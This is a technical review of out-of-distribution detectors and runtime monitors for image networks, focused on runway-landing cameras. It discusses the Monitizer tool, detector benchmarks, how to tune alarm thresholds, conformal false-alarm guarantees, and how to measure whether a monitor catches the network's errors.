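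The network's task also limits what a detector can notice. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a network that identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Even the best detectors had trouble telling moderately smoky frames from clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the smoke was often away from the instruments, in parts of the image the network had learned to disregard. They expect smoke to show up more strongly in a network trained to identify organs. By the same reasoning, fog beside a runway may barely change the internal values of a network trained to find runway corners, and a detector that reads those values would then miss it.

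### Private data and sealed networks

Public datasets rarely show what an operator's camera records. *One Model, Many Behaviors* comes from a team that also works on industrial sorting machines, which photograph falling nuts or grains and remove foreign objects. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) argue that the usual research datasets do not reproduce industrial conditions. They therefore took 3.1 million photographs with a prototype machine, covering 444 classes of objects, from wheat varieties to broken glass.

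Runway images are less scarce than they used to be. *LARD 2.0* (2026) draws on five data sources and labels images by whether they lie inside the ODD or in a band just around it. An engineer can use these images to try out detectors, but they can't show how her own camera behaves behind her aircraft's windscreen or which faults it develops after a few thousand hours.

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn hospitals to expect a fixed AI tool's performance to decline as equipment, imaging protocols, software and patients change, and recommend that each institution monitor its tools locally. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* adds that hospitals mostly do this in retrospect, by comparing past outputs with radiologists' labels, whereas a doctor needs to know whether to trust the result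 for the current patient. A pilot also needs to know whether to trust the current output, but has far less time to decide.

Operators also have reasons not to send their data elsewhere for testing. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that realistic OOD data can be costly, sensitive or infeasible to collect. Some of the team work at RTX, an aerospace and defence company. The aviation engineer described by Azeem and colleagues has a proprietary dataset. Neither paper explains why an aviation company would keep its images private, but a company that has paid for hundreds of test flights plausibly doesn't want to give the images to its competitors.

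The motive for withholding the network is better documented. *Michscan* (2025), a paper on detecting tampering with neural networks, notes that an owner who licenses out a network may provide only black-box access to protect intellectual property, so the customer sees only inputs and outputs. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners who develop safety-critical systems, some of them in the car industry. Four said they could see their machine learning model only as a black box, and one of them blamed a supplier who did not want to share the details.

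Black-box access rules out detectors that read internal values, but a company that buys a landing network to integrate into an aircraft may be able to negotiate partial access. *Michscan* uses the term "grey-box" for access to the inputs of a network's final layer, which are the feature vectors that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors need. A supplier could release these vectors without revealing the weights. Otherwise the supplier has to build the monitor and needs images from the integrator's camera to do so.

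### How Monitizer works

Monitizer lets the engineer run the comparison herself. She supplies the network, as a PyTorch file or in the exchange format ONNX, and her normal images, with a few lines of code to load them. She may also specify a detector, an objective and a search method. If she leaves these out, the tool runs its detectors untuned, with their default settings, and reports an AUROC for each type of unusual input.

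The library's 19 detectors include softmax, energy, nearest neighbour, Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor and the Gaussian monitor. Most have settings besides the threshold, such as the number of neighbours, and the tool can search for good values in three ways. Random search tries a given number of random combinations. Grid search divides the range of each setting into steps and tries every combination. Gradient descent starts from one combination and adjusts it in the direction that improves the result.

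The result depends on the engineer's objective, such as catching as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of normal ones. Azeem and colleagues call the share of normal images that the monitor accepts "accuracy on ID data", but it does not measure how often the network is right.

If the engineer names several threats, Monitizer tries different weightings and builds a monitor for each. With two threats, it also plots a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows how much detection of one threat falls as detection of the other improves. In the published example, the energy detector had to flag both everyday photographs and Japanese characters in a stream of handwritten digits. Almost every weighting led to the same balance. The monitor caught fewer Japanese characters only when all the weight was on the photographs, and it then accepted more of the normal digits.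 An engineer can learn from a result like this that she doesn't have to choose between the two threats.

The tool generates some of the unusual inputs by damaging the engineer's normal images, and the rest come from other datasets that somebody has to collect. The last column below gives a possible example of each class for a runway camera.

| Class | Source | Example for a network that reads digits | Possible runway counterpart |
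|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Generated | Random speckles | Sensor noise in low light |
| Perturbation | Generated | Blur, rotation, changed contrast, inverted colours | Defocus, steep bank, low sun |
| Wrong prediction | Generated | Pixels altered to mislead the network | Deliberate manipulation |
| Unseen object | Collected | Japanese characters | A motorway that looks like a runway |
| Unseen environment | Collected | House numbers photographed in the street | A runway in the desert |
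| New world | Collected | Photographs of animals and vehicles | The inside of a hangar |

The tool produces the generated classes for any dataset without extra effort, but the collected ones require work and judgement. An engineer who uses aerial photographs as "unusual" images has to check that none of them shows a runway, because the monitor would be right to accept one that did.

For each detection rate *p*, Monitizer can also give a 95% confidence interval,

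*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of test images. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 blurred images, the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The formula assumes independent images. A thousand consecutive frames from one approach are nearly copies of each other, so the true uncertainty would be much larger than the formula suggests.

A run took between two minutes and almost five hours on small research networks. The datasets supplied with Monitizer are all for image classification, so an engineer working on a landing network would first have to adapt many of the detectors to networks that output rectangles or runway corners.

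Another toolkit, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), collected over 30 methods in one code base, and researchers have since used it for many of the larger comparisons. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended it to larger datasets. PyTorch-OOD is a similar library. Azeem and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenOOD could not tune detectors, but Mondal and colleagues describe it as tuning them on a fixed set of unusual images for each benchmark. Monitizer instead lets the user choose the target and generates damaged versions of her own images for it.

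### Nineteen detectors on handwritten digits

To show why the target matters, Azeem and colleagues ran their detectors on a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table shows some of the 2024 results and a plain average over all twelve kinds of unusual input they tested. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the network's gradients, which measure how sharply the network's output responds to changes in its weights. MDS is a version of the Mahalanobis distance.

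| Detector | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Inverted colours | Japanese characters | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 89 | 88 | 20 | 0 | 84 | 57 |
| MDS | 62 | 28 | 64 | 100 | 98 | 78 |
| ReAct | 56 | 49 | 51 | 92 | 84 | 70 |
| Softmax | 61 | 60 | 46 | 56 | 82 | 68 |
| MDS on another processor | 55 | 54 | 46 | 12 | 53 | 49 |

GradNorm came first on noise, with an AUROC of 89, and joint last on inverted images, with an AUROC of 0. The 0 means that it ranked every inverted digit as less suspicious than every normal one, so any threshold low enough to catch a single inverted image would also flag all the normal ones. Reversing the score would raise the 0 to 100 but lower the 89 to 11.

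Scores below 50 occur in practice because networks can be more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found this with surgical instruments. When the network labelled an instrument in normal frames a "grasper", correctly or not, its average softmax probability was 79%. For unfamiliar robotic instruments from operations on pigs, the average for the same label was 94%, so a softmax detector would rate the unknown instruments as more trustworthy.

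Some of the low values in the digit table may come from the default settings or from an evaluation that read the score in the wrong direction. The Gaussian monitor has an AUROC of 0 on inverted images. Yet in another experiment in the same paper, a tuned Gaussian monitor flagged every inverted digit while accepting 71% of the normal ones, which requires an AUROC of at least 71. The nearest-neighbour detector shows a similar pattern, so its 0 on inverted digits may not reflect a real weakness either. An engineer who gets an AUROC near 0 should check the sign of the score before rejecting the detector.

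More worryingly, the last row of the table shows that MDS had the highest average of all the detectors on a graphics processor but fell to chance on an ordinary processor. Its AUROC on inverted images dropped from 100 to 12. Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding. The two processors' results differed by up to a millionth, and a standard function for estimating the covariance matrix greatly magnified the differences. A developer who selects a detector on a workstation therefore has to repeat the test on the aircraft's own computer.

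### No consistent winner by late 2026

The digit experiment is old and small, so later work is a better test of whether any one detector performs best everywhere. The two studies by Krumpl and colleagues and the one by Gutbrod and colleagues each compared more than 20 detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers, using 655 photographs that ImageNet's creators had mislabelled and that show none of its 1,000 classes. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) used a single network, CLIP, which relates images to text, and changed the data from everyday photographs to microscope images of bowel tissue.

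| Comparison | Images | Best detector | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Medical | MDSEns, Mahalanobis distances from several layers | Responds mainly to changes in equipment and appearance |
| Krumpl and colleagues, 56 networks | Everyday photographs | SCALE, which rescales internal values | Varies widely with the training procedure |
| Krumpl and colleagues, sorting machine | Food and foreign objects | GRAM, which records how features vary together in several layers | Misses 36% of unfamiliar foods |
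| Rozumnyi and colleagues | Mislabelled photographs | Mostly versions of the Mahalanobis distance | Misses about two thirds even with the best networks |
| Wisell and Sekeh | Photographs, then tissue | Energy on photographs, Mahalanobis distance on tissue | Energy falls below chance on the main tissue set |

The miss rates in the table assume a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

No detector did best in every test. SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks but came fourteenth of 22 on the sorting machine. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared detectors on one network and fifteen sets of unusual images. Mahalanobis++, which first scales the feature vectors to equal length, did best on seven sets, and six other detectors shared the remaining eight. Wisell and Sekeh found that MCM, which compares an image with the names of the known classes, had an AUROC of 98 on one set of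 photographs and 31 on tissue images, using the same network for both.

New detectors have not removed the need to fit a monitor to its network and data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents stable average performance as its method's main strength and reports that other methods beat it on some datasets.

However, detectors that use internal features tended to do better on the fairly uniform medical and industrial images, while detectors based on the output did comparatively well on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that uniform images and few classes produce more compact clusters in feature space, which makes outliers easier to spot. Runway approaches are also fairly uniform, so feature-based detectors are a reasonable starting point for a landing system. But this is an extrapolation, since all five comparisons concern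 classification.

GRAM is arguably the most consistent detector, ranking second across the 56 networks and first on the sorting machine. It still makes mistakes that no human would. At the threshold that accepted 95% of almonds, it also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. A more serious problem for aviation is that it detects unfamiliar images rather than errors. When Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each detector separates right from wrong answers on familiar photographs, GRAM's AUROC was 50, which is chance. The plain softmax score reached 85, despite having one of the poorer average ranks in the main comparison. A monitor based on GRAM might flag a desert airfield but would probably accept the taxiway on a clear day.

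According to Krumpl and colleagues, the detectors that lead the established benchmarks usually remain reliable for a network trained in the standard way. For a network trained with advanced methods, they advise engineers to prefer detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour or GRAM, or to run their own evaluation. For a safety-critical system, running one's own evaluation is hard to avoid, because the results on tissue show that even an unchanged network needs a fresh comparison of detectors when the images change.

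### How far to trust an automatic choice

A tool can run such an evaluation automatically, but the quality of the detector it selects depends on the objective and the test images. In one experiment, Azeem and colleagues tuned four detectors to flag everyday photographs shown to the digit network while accepting at least 70% of normal digits, then tested them on other inputs. The figures are the percentages of images that raised an alarm.

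| Monitor | Normal digits | Photographs (the target) | Noisy digits | Blurred digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29 | 99 | 29 | 20 |
| ODIN | 17 | 2 | 19 | 18 |
| Box | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Energy | 3 | 17 | 8 | 6 |

The Gaussian monitor is easily the best when judged by its target. But it raised an alarm on 29% of noisy digits and 29% of normal ones, so its alarms don't help detect noise. It flagged blurred digits less often than normal ones. An engineer who chose it for its 99% result would have a monitor that was useless against two of the most likely camera faults.

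The comparison was also uneven, because all four monitors were allowed to reject up to 30% of normal digits but only the Gaussian one came close. The energy monitor rejected 3% and could probably have caught many more photographs if it had been set to reject more inputs. The settings came from a random search, which apparently missed better ones. Azeem and colleagues take the result as evidence that each detector needs proper optimisation. When they tuned for Japanese characters instead, using a grid search for the energy monitor, that monitor beat the Gaussian one on noisy, blurred and rotated digits.

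A minimum accuracy of 70% on normal data is also far too low for a landing system. It allows alarms on 30% of normal frames, and nearly all of these would be false if the network handles normal frames well. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would then produce about three false alarms every second. Krumpl and colleagues say that even a sorting machine typically can't be allowed to reject 5% of good items. They propose testing detectors at a threshold that accepts 99%, where GRAM missed 55% of unfamiliar foods instead of 36%. Monitizer users can set a stricter minimum, which may well change the ranking.

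Generated images may also fail to resemble the faults that will occur. On the sorting machine, GRAM missed fewer than 1% of the images with simulated camera failures and transmission errors, but 20% of real foreign objects. A high score on generated faults is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect unfamiliar content. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar gap when it tested ten methods for a related task, predicting how well a network will perform on new data. The methods worked on artificially corrupted images but performed poorly on the varied changes found in natural ones.

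Tuning a detector on generated noise can also lead to bad settings. Mondal and colleagues used images of random noise to tune a nearest-neighbour detector, whose only setting is the number of neighbours. The detector had an AUROC of 64 on photographs of plants and animals, compared with 86 when it was tuned on normal images altered to mislead the network. Detectors with more settings often performed worse too, probably because they fitted the noise too closely.

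None of these studies compares simulated faults with recordings from a failing aircraft camera, but there is reason to expect them to differ. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, whereas condensation, an insect on the lens or a dead row of pixels affects connected areas. The adhesive tape in the DLR experiment was a real obstruction of this kind, and it barely showed up in three of the four image properties. If an operator has maintenance records and a few hundred faulty images, simulated faults cannot be assumed to replace them as test data.

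Mondal and colleagues propose a way to tune a detector without any unusual images. They remove some classes from the training data, train a new network on the rest, and tune the detector to flag the missing classes. They repeat this with different classes and keep the settings that work best on average. The results were generally comparable to those from tuning on the benchmark's own unusual images. A runway network has only one class, but an engineer could perhaps leave out all snowy airfields or all airfields in one region instead. Each round requires training the network again, and the tuned settings come from networks slightly different from the one used in flight.

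Even a small amount of labelled data from the actual domain can help more than a clever method of selection. In Wisell and Sekeh's system, three language-model agents choose detectors for each image. A labelled sample of normal and unusual tissue determines how much each detector counts. If *A* is its AUROC on this sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight is

*w* = max(0, 2*A* − 1),

so a detector no better than chance has no influence. The system reached an AUROC of 76 on the main tissue set, against 69 for an unweighted combination of all nine detectors. Random selection with the same weights did just as well, at 77. The labelled images had made the difference, and 50 of them were enough to exclude the four detectors that fell below chance. This is encouraging for an operator with her own data, with the reservation that half of the test images were unusual tissue of known types. Cheng,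 Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, likewise stress that rigorous monitor design depends on the availability of data from outside the operational domain. A landing system's most dangerous inputs may be ones of which nobody has an example.

The best argument for a tool like Monitizer is that it exposes trade-offs that exist whether or not anyone writes them down. An engineer who picks a detector because it led a benchmark accepts some rate of false alarms and some neglected threats without knowing what they are. With an explicit objective and results for each class, she and any colleague who reviews her choice can see that the Gaussian monitor fails on noise. This works only for the classes she tests, and only if she reads the whole table, because an average or a single target can hide a complete failure.

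In their appendix, Azeem and colleagues describe an engineer called Alice who wants to detect noisy radar data on a drone, on condition that the monitor labels no more than 80% of the good images as noisy. As written, this would allow false alarms on four out of five good images, so they presumably meant 20%. Because the condition is written down, a reviewer can find the mistake before the drone flies.

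## Setting the alarm threshold when the threat is unknown

Alice's written condition limits false alarms but doesn't specify the score at which her drone's alarm should sound. She has to set this threshold before the first flight, using data she already has, even though the drone may meet hazards she has never seen.

A good AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but not where it lies. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.848 that caught anywhere from 61% to 97% of the network's errors, depending on how its threshold was tuned.

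AUROC is more useful for choosing a detector than for setting its threshold, which the engineer must still do afterwards. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for systems that learn by trial and error. It compares choosing a detector by AUROC with choosing one by the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Both methods led to the same choice for eight of nine types of anomaly.

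### From a rate per frame to alarms per hour

The usual recipe in research papers is to accept 95% of normal data. This puts all detectors on the same footing, but the other 5% adds up quickly on an aircraft. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and

false alarms per hour = false-alarm rate per frame × frames per second × 3,600.

The last column below assumes an approach of 90 seconds, the time an aircraft needs to fly three nautical miles at 120 knots.

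| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | False alarms per approach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 | 135 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 108 | 2.7 |
| 0.001% | About 1 | 0.03 |

These averages hold even if false alarms cluster, but clustering changes what the pilot experiences. If the frames were independent, a rate of 0.1% would cause at least one false alarm in about 93% of approaches. If false alarms came in bursts of 30 frames, the same 108 an hour would amount to three or four one-second interruptions. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row before alerting the pilot removes isolated false alarms but not bursts.

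The false-alarm rate in service can also be much higher than the rate the engineer chose. With the 1% cut-offs that Dario and colleagues give as an example, their image-property check should reject at most 8% of images similar to the training data. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, and most of those rejections were false alarms. The test images showed runways that were not in the training data, and some, unlike the training images, came from outside the landing cone. When they added light sensor noise, the check rejected practically every image, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly.

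### Tuning on four sets of images

An engineer might try to improve on a fixed percentage by tuning the threshold on example threats. Dang and colleagues tested how well this works when the examples differ from the threats the monitor later faces.

The experiment covered 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two network architectures and four detectors: maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and box abstraction. Two of the collections contain small everyday photographs and the third contains house numbers. Each monitor was tested against nine threats, one at a time. Three were new kinds of image, three were changes in appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three were attacks that alter an image slightly to mislead the network. A good monitor had to reject the network's wrong outputs and accept its correct ones, however unusual the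 image looked.

For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images.

| Tuning set | Normal images | The threat to come | The other eight threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | Yes | No | No |
| Normal and target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normal and others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then tested each threshold on fresh normal images mixed with fresh images of the target threat. With 24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets, this made 864 experiments for each measure used to pick the threshold.

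The measure they tried first was the F1 score, a common choice. If a monitor catches *C* errors, misses *M* and raises *F* false alarms, then

F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*).

In 116 of the 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 was so low that the monitor rejected every test image. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven mix of right and wrong outputs in the tuning sets. Suppose a set has 1,000 images, most of them showing threats, and the network gets 800 wrong. With a sensible threshold, the monitor catches 600 errors and raises 20 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 1,200 / 1,420, or 0.85. Rejecting all 1,000 images gives 1,600 / 1,800, or 0.89. Rejecting everything scores higher because only 200 outputs are correct, which limits the number of false alarms to 200.

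Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first repeats images from the smaller group until right and wrong outputs are roughly balanced, then uses F1 as before. The second replaces F1 with the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0, while the sensible threshold above has √(0.75 × 0.90), or 0.82. Balanced F1 generally led to monitors that caught more errors, and the g-mean led to fewer false alarms.

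### What knowing the threat is worth

Monitors performed best when tuned on normal images plus images of the target threat, and Dang and colleagues conclude that engineers can't expect comparable performance without knowing the threat in advance. Adding the target threat to a tuning set that already contained the other eight threats made no significant difference, because its images were too small a share of the set to move the threshold.

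Generic threats, which an engineer can easily download or generate as a substitute, did not reliably help. Adding them to the normal images improved the results when tuning with balanced F1 but worsened them when tuning with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach, which was the g-mean for normal images alone and balanced F1 for normal images plus generic threats. Normal images alone did better on g-mean, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. They advise an engineer who cannot name the threat to tune on normal images alone, using the g-mean. An engineer who can name it should add only that threat.

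The Mahalanobis detector mentioned above shows how generic threats can do harm. Its target threat was an attack on a classifier of everyday photographs. This is an extreme case, which Dang and colleagues picked because the thresholds varied so much.

| Tuning set | Measure | Errors caught | False alarms among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | Balanced F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Normal and target | Balanced F1 | 91% | 32% |
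| Normal and others | Balanced F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Normal only | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Normal and target | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Normal and others | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

The eight other threats ranged from barely visible changes to drastic ones, which spread the scores widely. Some correct outputs had very high suspicion scores, so tuning by g-mean raised the threshold to avoid rejecting them. The monitor then missed 39% of the combined errors from the attack and the normal images.

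None of these thresholds would be usable on an aircraft. At 30 frames a second, false alarms on 29% of correct outputs mean about 31,000 false alarms an hour. The g-mean leads to such rates because it gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight, however rare errors are in service. Balanced measures use the same weighting, so the g-mean thresholds' advantage over the 95% recipe on those measures is not very informative. The 95% recipe raised fewer false alarms, but still too many for a landing system.

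The finding about tuning data is more likely to apply to aviation, though all the experiments used classification. The statistical tests compared ranks, so they show which tuning set tended to perform better but not by how much. Tuning on normal images also requires the network to get some of them wrong. The networks tested got 7% to 27% of normal images wrong, but an accurate landing network would make few errors to tune on.

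Later work has found a similar problem in the detectors themselves. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) studied detectors fitted to a collection of unusual images. Researchers usually test such detectors on images held back from the same collection, but Lee and Kang held back the whole collection. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, a linear formula over all the feature values had an AUROC of 94.5 on the usual test but only 74.7 on collections that were new to it. A score with nothing to tune reached 80.8, so the formula's entire lead over it came from recognising particular collections.

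The exception was a detector with a single adjustable constant. When Lee and Kang chose the constant on one designated validation collection, the detector's performance held up on the others. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this doesn't prove that alarm thresholds transfer equally well, but it is a good reason to fit as few settings as possible when the threat is unknown. They also tried the method of Mondal and colleagues, which tunes a detector by treating some known classes as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-100 this did worse than the untuned score, and the chosen constant varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out.

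### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

If examples of other threats are a poor guide, the engineer can at least control how often the monitor raises false alarms in normal flight. Conformal calibration does this for any detector, regardless of how well it detects threats. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains the method and its limits.

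The engineer collects *n* images that the network handled correctly and that played no part in training the network or the detector. She records their suspicion scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. When a new image arrives with score *s*, the monitor computes its p-value,

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1),

and raises an alarm if *p* is at most α, the false-alarm rate she is willing to accept.

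The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the new image is another normal one that the network handles correctly. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking, so *p* is equally likely to be 1/(*n* + 1), 2/(*n* + 1) and so on up to 1. Therefore

P(*p* ≤ α) = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋ / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties between scores can only make alarms rarer. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it does assume that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent images taken under the same conditions meet this requirement.

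With *n* = 999 and α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a fixed threshold, the tenth-highest calibration score. If six calibration images score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 7/1,000 and the alarm sounds. If fourteen do, *p* is 15/1,000 and the monitor accepts the image. The smallest possible *p* is 1/1,000, so with α below 0.1% the monitor could never raise an alarm. A target of one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second would require at least 107,999 calibration images.

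The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and she has only one. Bates and colleagues show that the actual false-alarm rate for a single set follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋. In the example this is Beta(10, 990), and 90% of calibration sets give an actual rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With α = 0.1% the spread is wider relative to α, and about one set in twenty gives a rate above 0.3%, or more than 320 false alarms an hour instead of 108. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula with 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the observed spread matched it closely.

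A stricter cut-off protects against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for a cut-off that keeps the true false-alarm rate below a limit α with a chosen probability. For 999 calibration images, a limit of 1% and a probability of 90%, the alarm should sound only for scores above the sixth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth-highest.

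### Why the guarantee does not cover misses

The calculation uses only images that the network handled correctly, so it cannot limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the guarantee by raising an alarm on 1% of images, good or bad. The taxiway on a clear day still raises no alarm if its score is ordinary. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), a study of robots, acknowledges this limit and adds that the bound does not cover successes in unfamiliar conditions either. A desert airfield could therefore set off any number of false alarms even if the network finds every runway.

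A low false-alarm rate doesn't make each alarm trustworthy. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats any input that scores above the conformal threshold as reliably unfamiliar, because familiar inputs rarely score that high. But dangerous inputs may be even rarer than high-scoring familiar ones. If one frame in 1,000 has a wrong output, and the monitor catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 8% of its alarms will be for wrong outputs.

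To limit misses, an engineer has to calibrate on failures. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, did this for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings to estimate the aircraft's position and heading, and rain or snow could make the estimates useless. They recorded 100 runs in varied weather. For each run in which the network failed, they noted the suspicion score at the first moment when the estimate was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They then set the threshold low enough to catch all but a chosen share δ of these failures. With *N* recorded failures, the probability that a failure occurs without an alarm is at most

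δ + 1/(*N* + 1) + *D*,

where *D* measures how much failures in service differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for no difference to 1. In 900 further runs with the same mix of weather, the miss rate stayed within the bound. The false-alarm rate was close to zero even when the permitted miss rate was only 5%.

This is good evidence that the method works for known threats, but for an unknown threat, *D* could be anything. The number of recorded failures also limits how strict the bound can be. For example, a useful monitor with a permitted miss rate of 1% needs at least 100 of them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies a similar idea to warnings for test pilots, who can specify an acceptable miss rate, but it is a proof of concept.

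### Correlated frames

Video breaks the exchangeability assumption because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, 999 frames cover only 33 seconds of a single approach, and the scores on the next flight may all be higher.

She can avoid this problem by counting approaches instead of frames. She records the highest score in each of 999 normal approaches and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of these maxima. If the approaches are exchangeable, at most 1% of normal approaches will contain a false alarm. By comparison, a 1% rate per frame produces an average of 27 false alarms per approach. However, she needs 999 normal approaches, and the monitor will miss more errors because the threshold is higher.

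*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this method for a two-armed robot, after smoothing the scores over 50 time steps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. Both guarantees fail if conditions change, and the first paper lists sensor drift, worn hardware and different operators among the likely causes of such changes.

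If a distant, faint runway normally gets a high suspicion score, a single threshold for the whole approach that tolerates this score will be too lenient near the ground. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) vary the threshold over the course of a robot's task while limiting false alarms over the whole run. On an aircraft, the threshold could vary with distance from the runway instead of time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also tests its monitor on tasks that were absent from calibration, where the guarantee on false alarms no longer strictly applies.

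### Changed conditions

Counting landing approaches does not help if the engineer calibrates the threshold in summer and the aircraft flies in winter. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two ways to handle such a change, using case studies on predicting collisions with walls and with other vehicles. Robust conformal prediction assumes that the new conditions lie within a stated statistical distance of the old ones and widens the safety margin to cover that distance. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting the margin in response to recent errors and can cope with any change, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

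Both methods are difficult to apply to a landing camera. One needs the statistical distance to the threat, which nobody can state when the threat is unknown. The adaptive method needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. A vehicle can detect within seconds whether it has hit a wall, but an aircraft can't detect an error in its runway estimate without another source of position to compare it with.

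*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights the calibration scores unequally and proves a false-alarm guarantee that does not require exchangeability. But a threshold that adapts to recent data could also adapt to a fault. If a lens slowly fogs up, the scores rise, the threshold may rise too, and the monitor may come to accept foggy images as normal.

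It may be safer to keep the threshold fixed and watch separately for changed conditions. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that does this with a stream of p-values. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values will be lower than they should be. As long as conditions stay the same and the p-values are valid, the bets are at best fair, and the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. Reaching 100 units is therefore strong evidence that conditions have changed.

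Another option is to specify the average time until a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that the risk of an early false alarm can be substantial even when this average is long. Its procedures therefore also limit the probability of a false alarm within the first *m* observations to *m*/γ, where γ is the guaranteed average number of observations before a false alarm. With one observation per approach and γ = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 approaches is at most 1%.

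Using one observation per approach also largely avoids the problem of correlated frames. It suits gradual changes, such as a deteriorating lens or a new season, but is too slow for a fault that appears during a single approach. These methods are largely untested on landing cameras. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal calibration to runway images, but uses it to enlarge the predicted rectangle so that it contains the true runway with a chosen probability, not to decide when an alarm should sound.

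## Measuring whether a monitor makes the system safer

A guaranteed false-alarm rate limits how often a monitor interrupts normal flight, but it doesn't show that the monitor makes flying safer. To measure that, an engineer has to run the network on labelled images, identify its errors, and count how many of them the monitor catches. Much of the research on detectors instead counts how many unusual images the detector flags.

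### Unusual images and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should not be judged by how many unusual images it detects. A detector that looks only for unusual images will miss the mistakes a network makes on images much like its training data. It will also needlessly reject the network's correct outputs on many unusual images.

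The category of unusual images is also vague. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the photographs stopped being familiar. It is much clearer whether an output is wrong, at least for labelled images.

To measure how much the difference between detecting unusual images and detecting the network's errors matters, one study simulated a perfect detector of unusual images. This needs no algorithm, because the experimenters know which images they added to the normal test set. They used two network architectures and 27 sets of unusual images. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some were altered in brightness or sharpness, and some contained attacks meant to mislead the network. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector still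 missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images and attacks.

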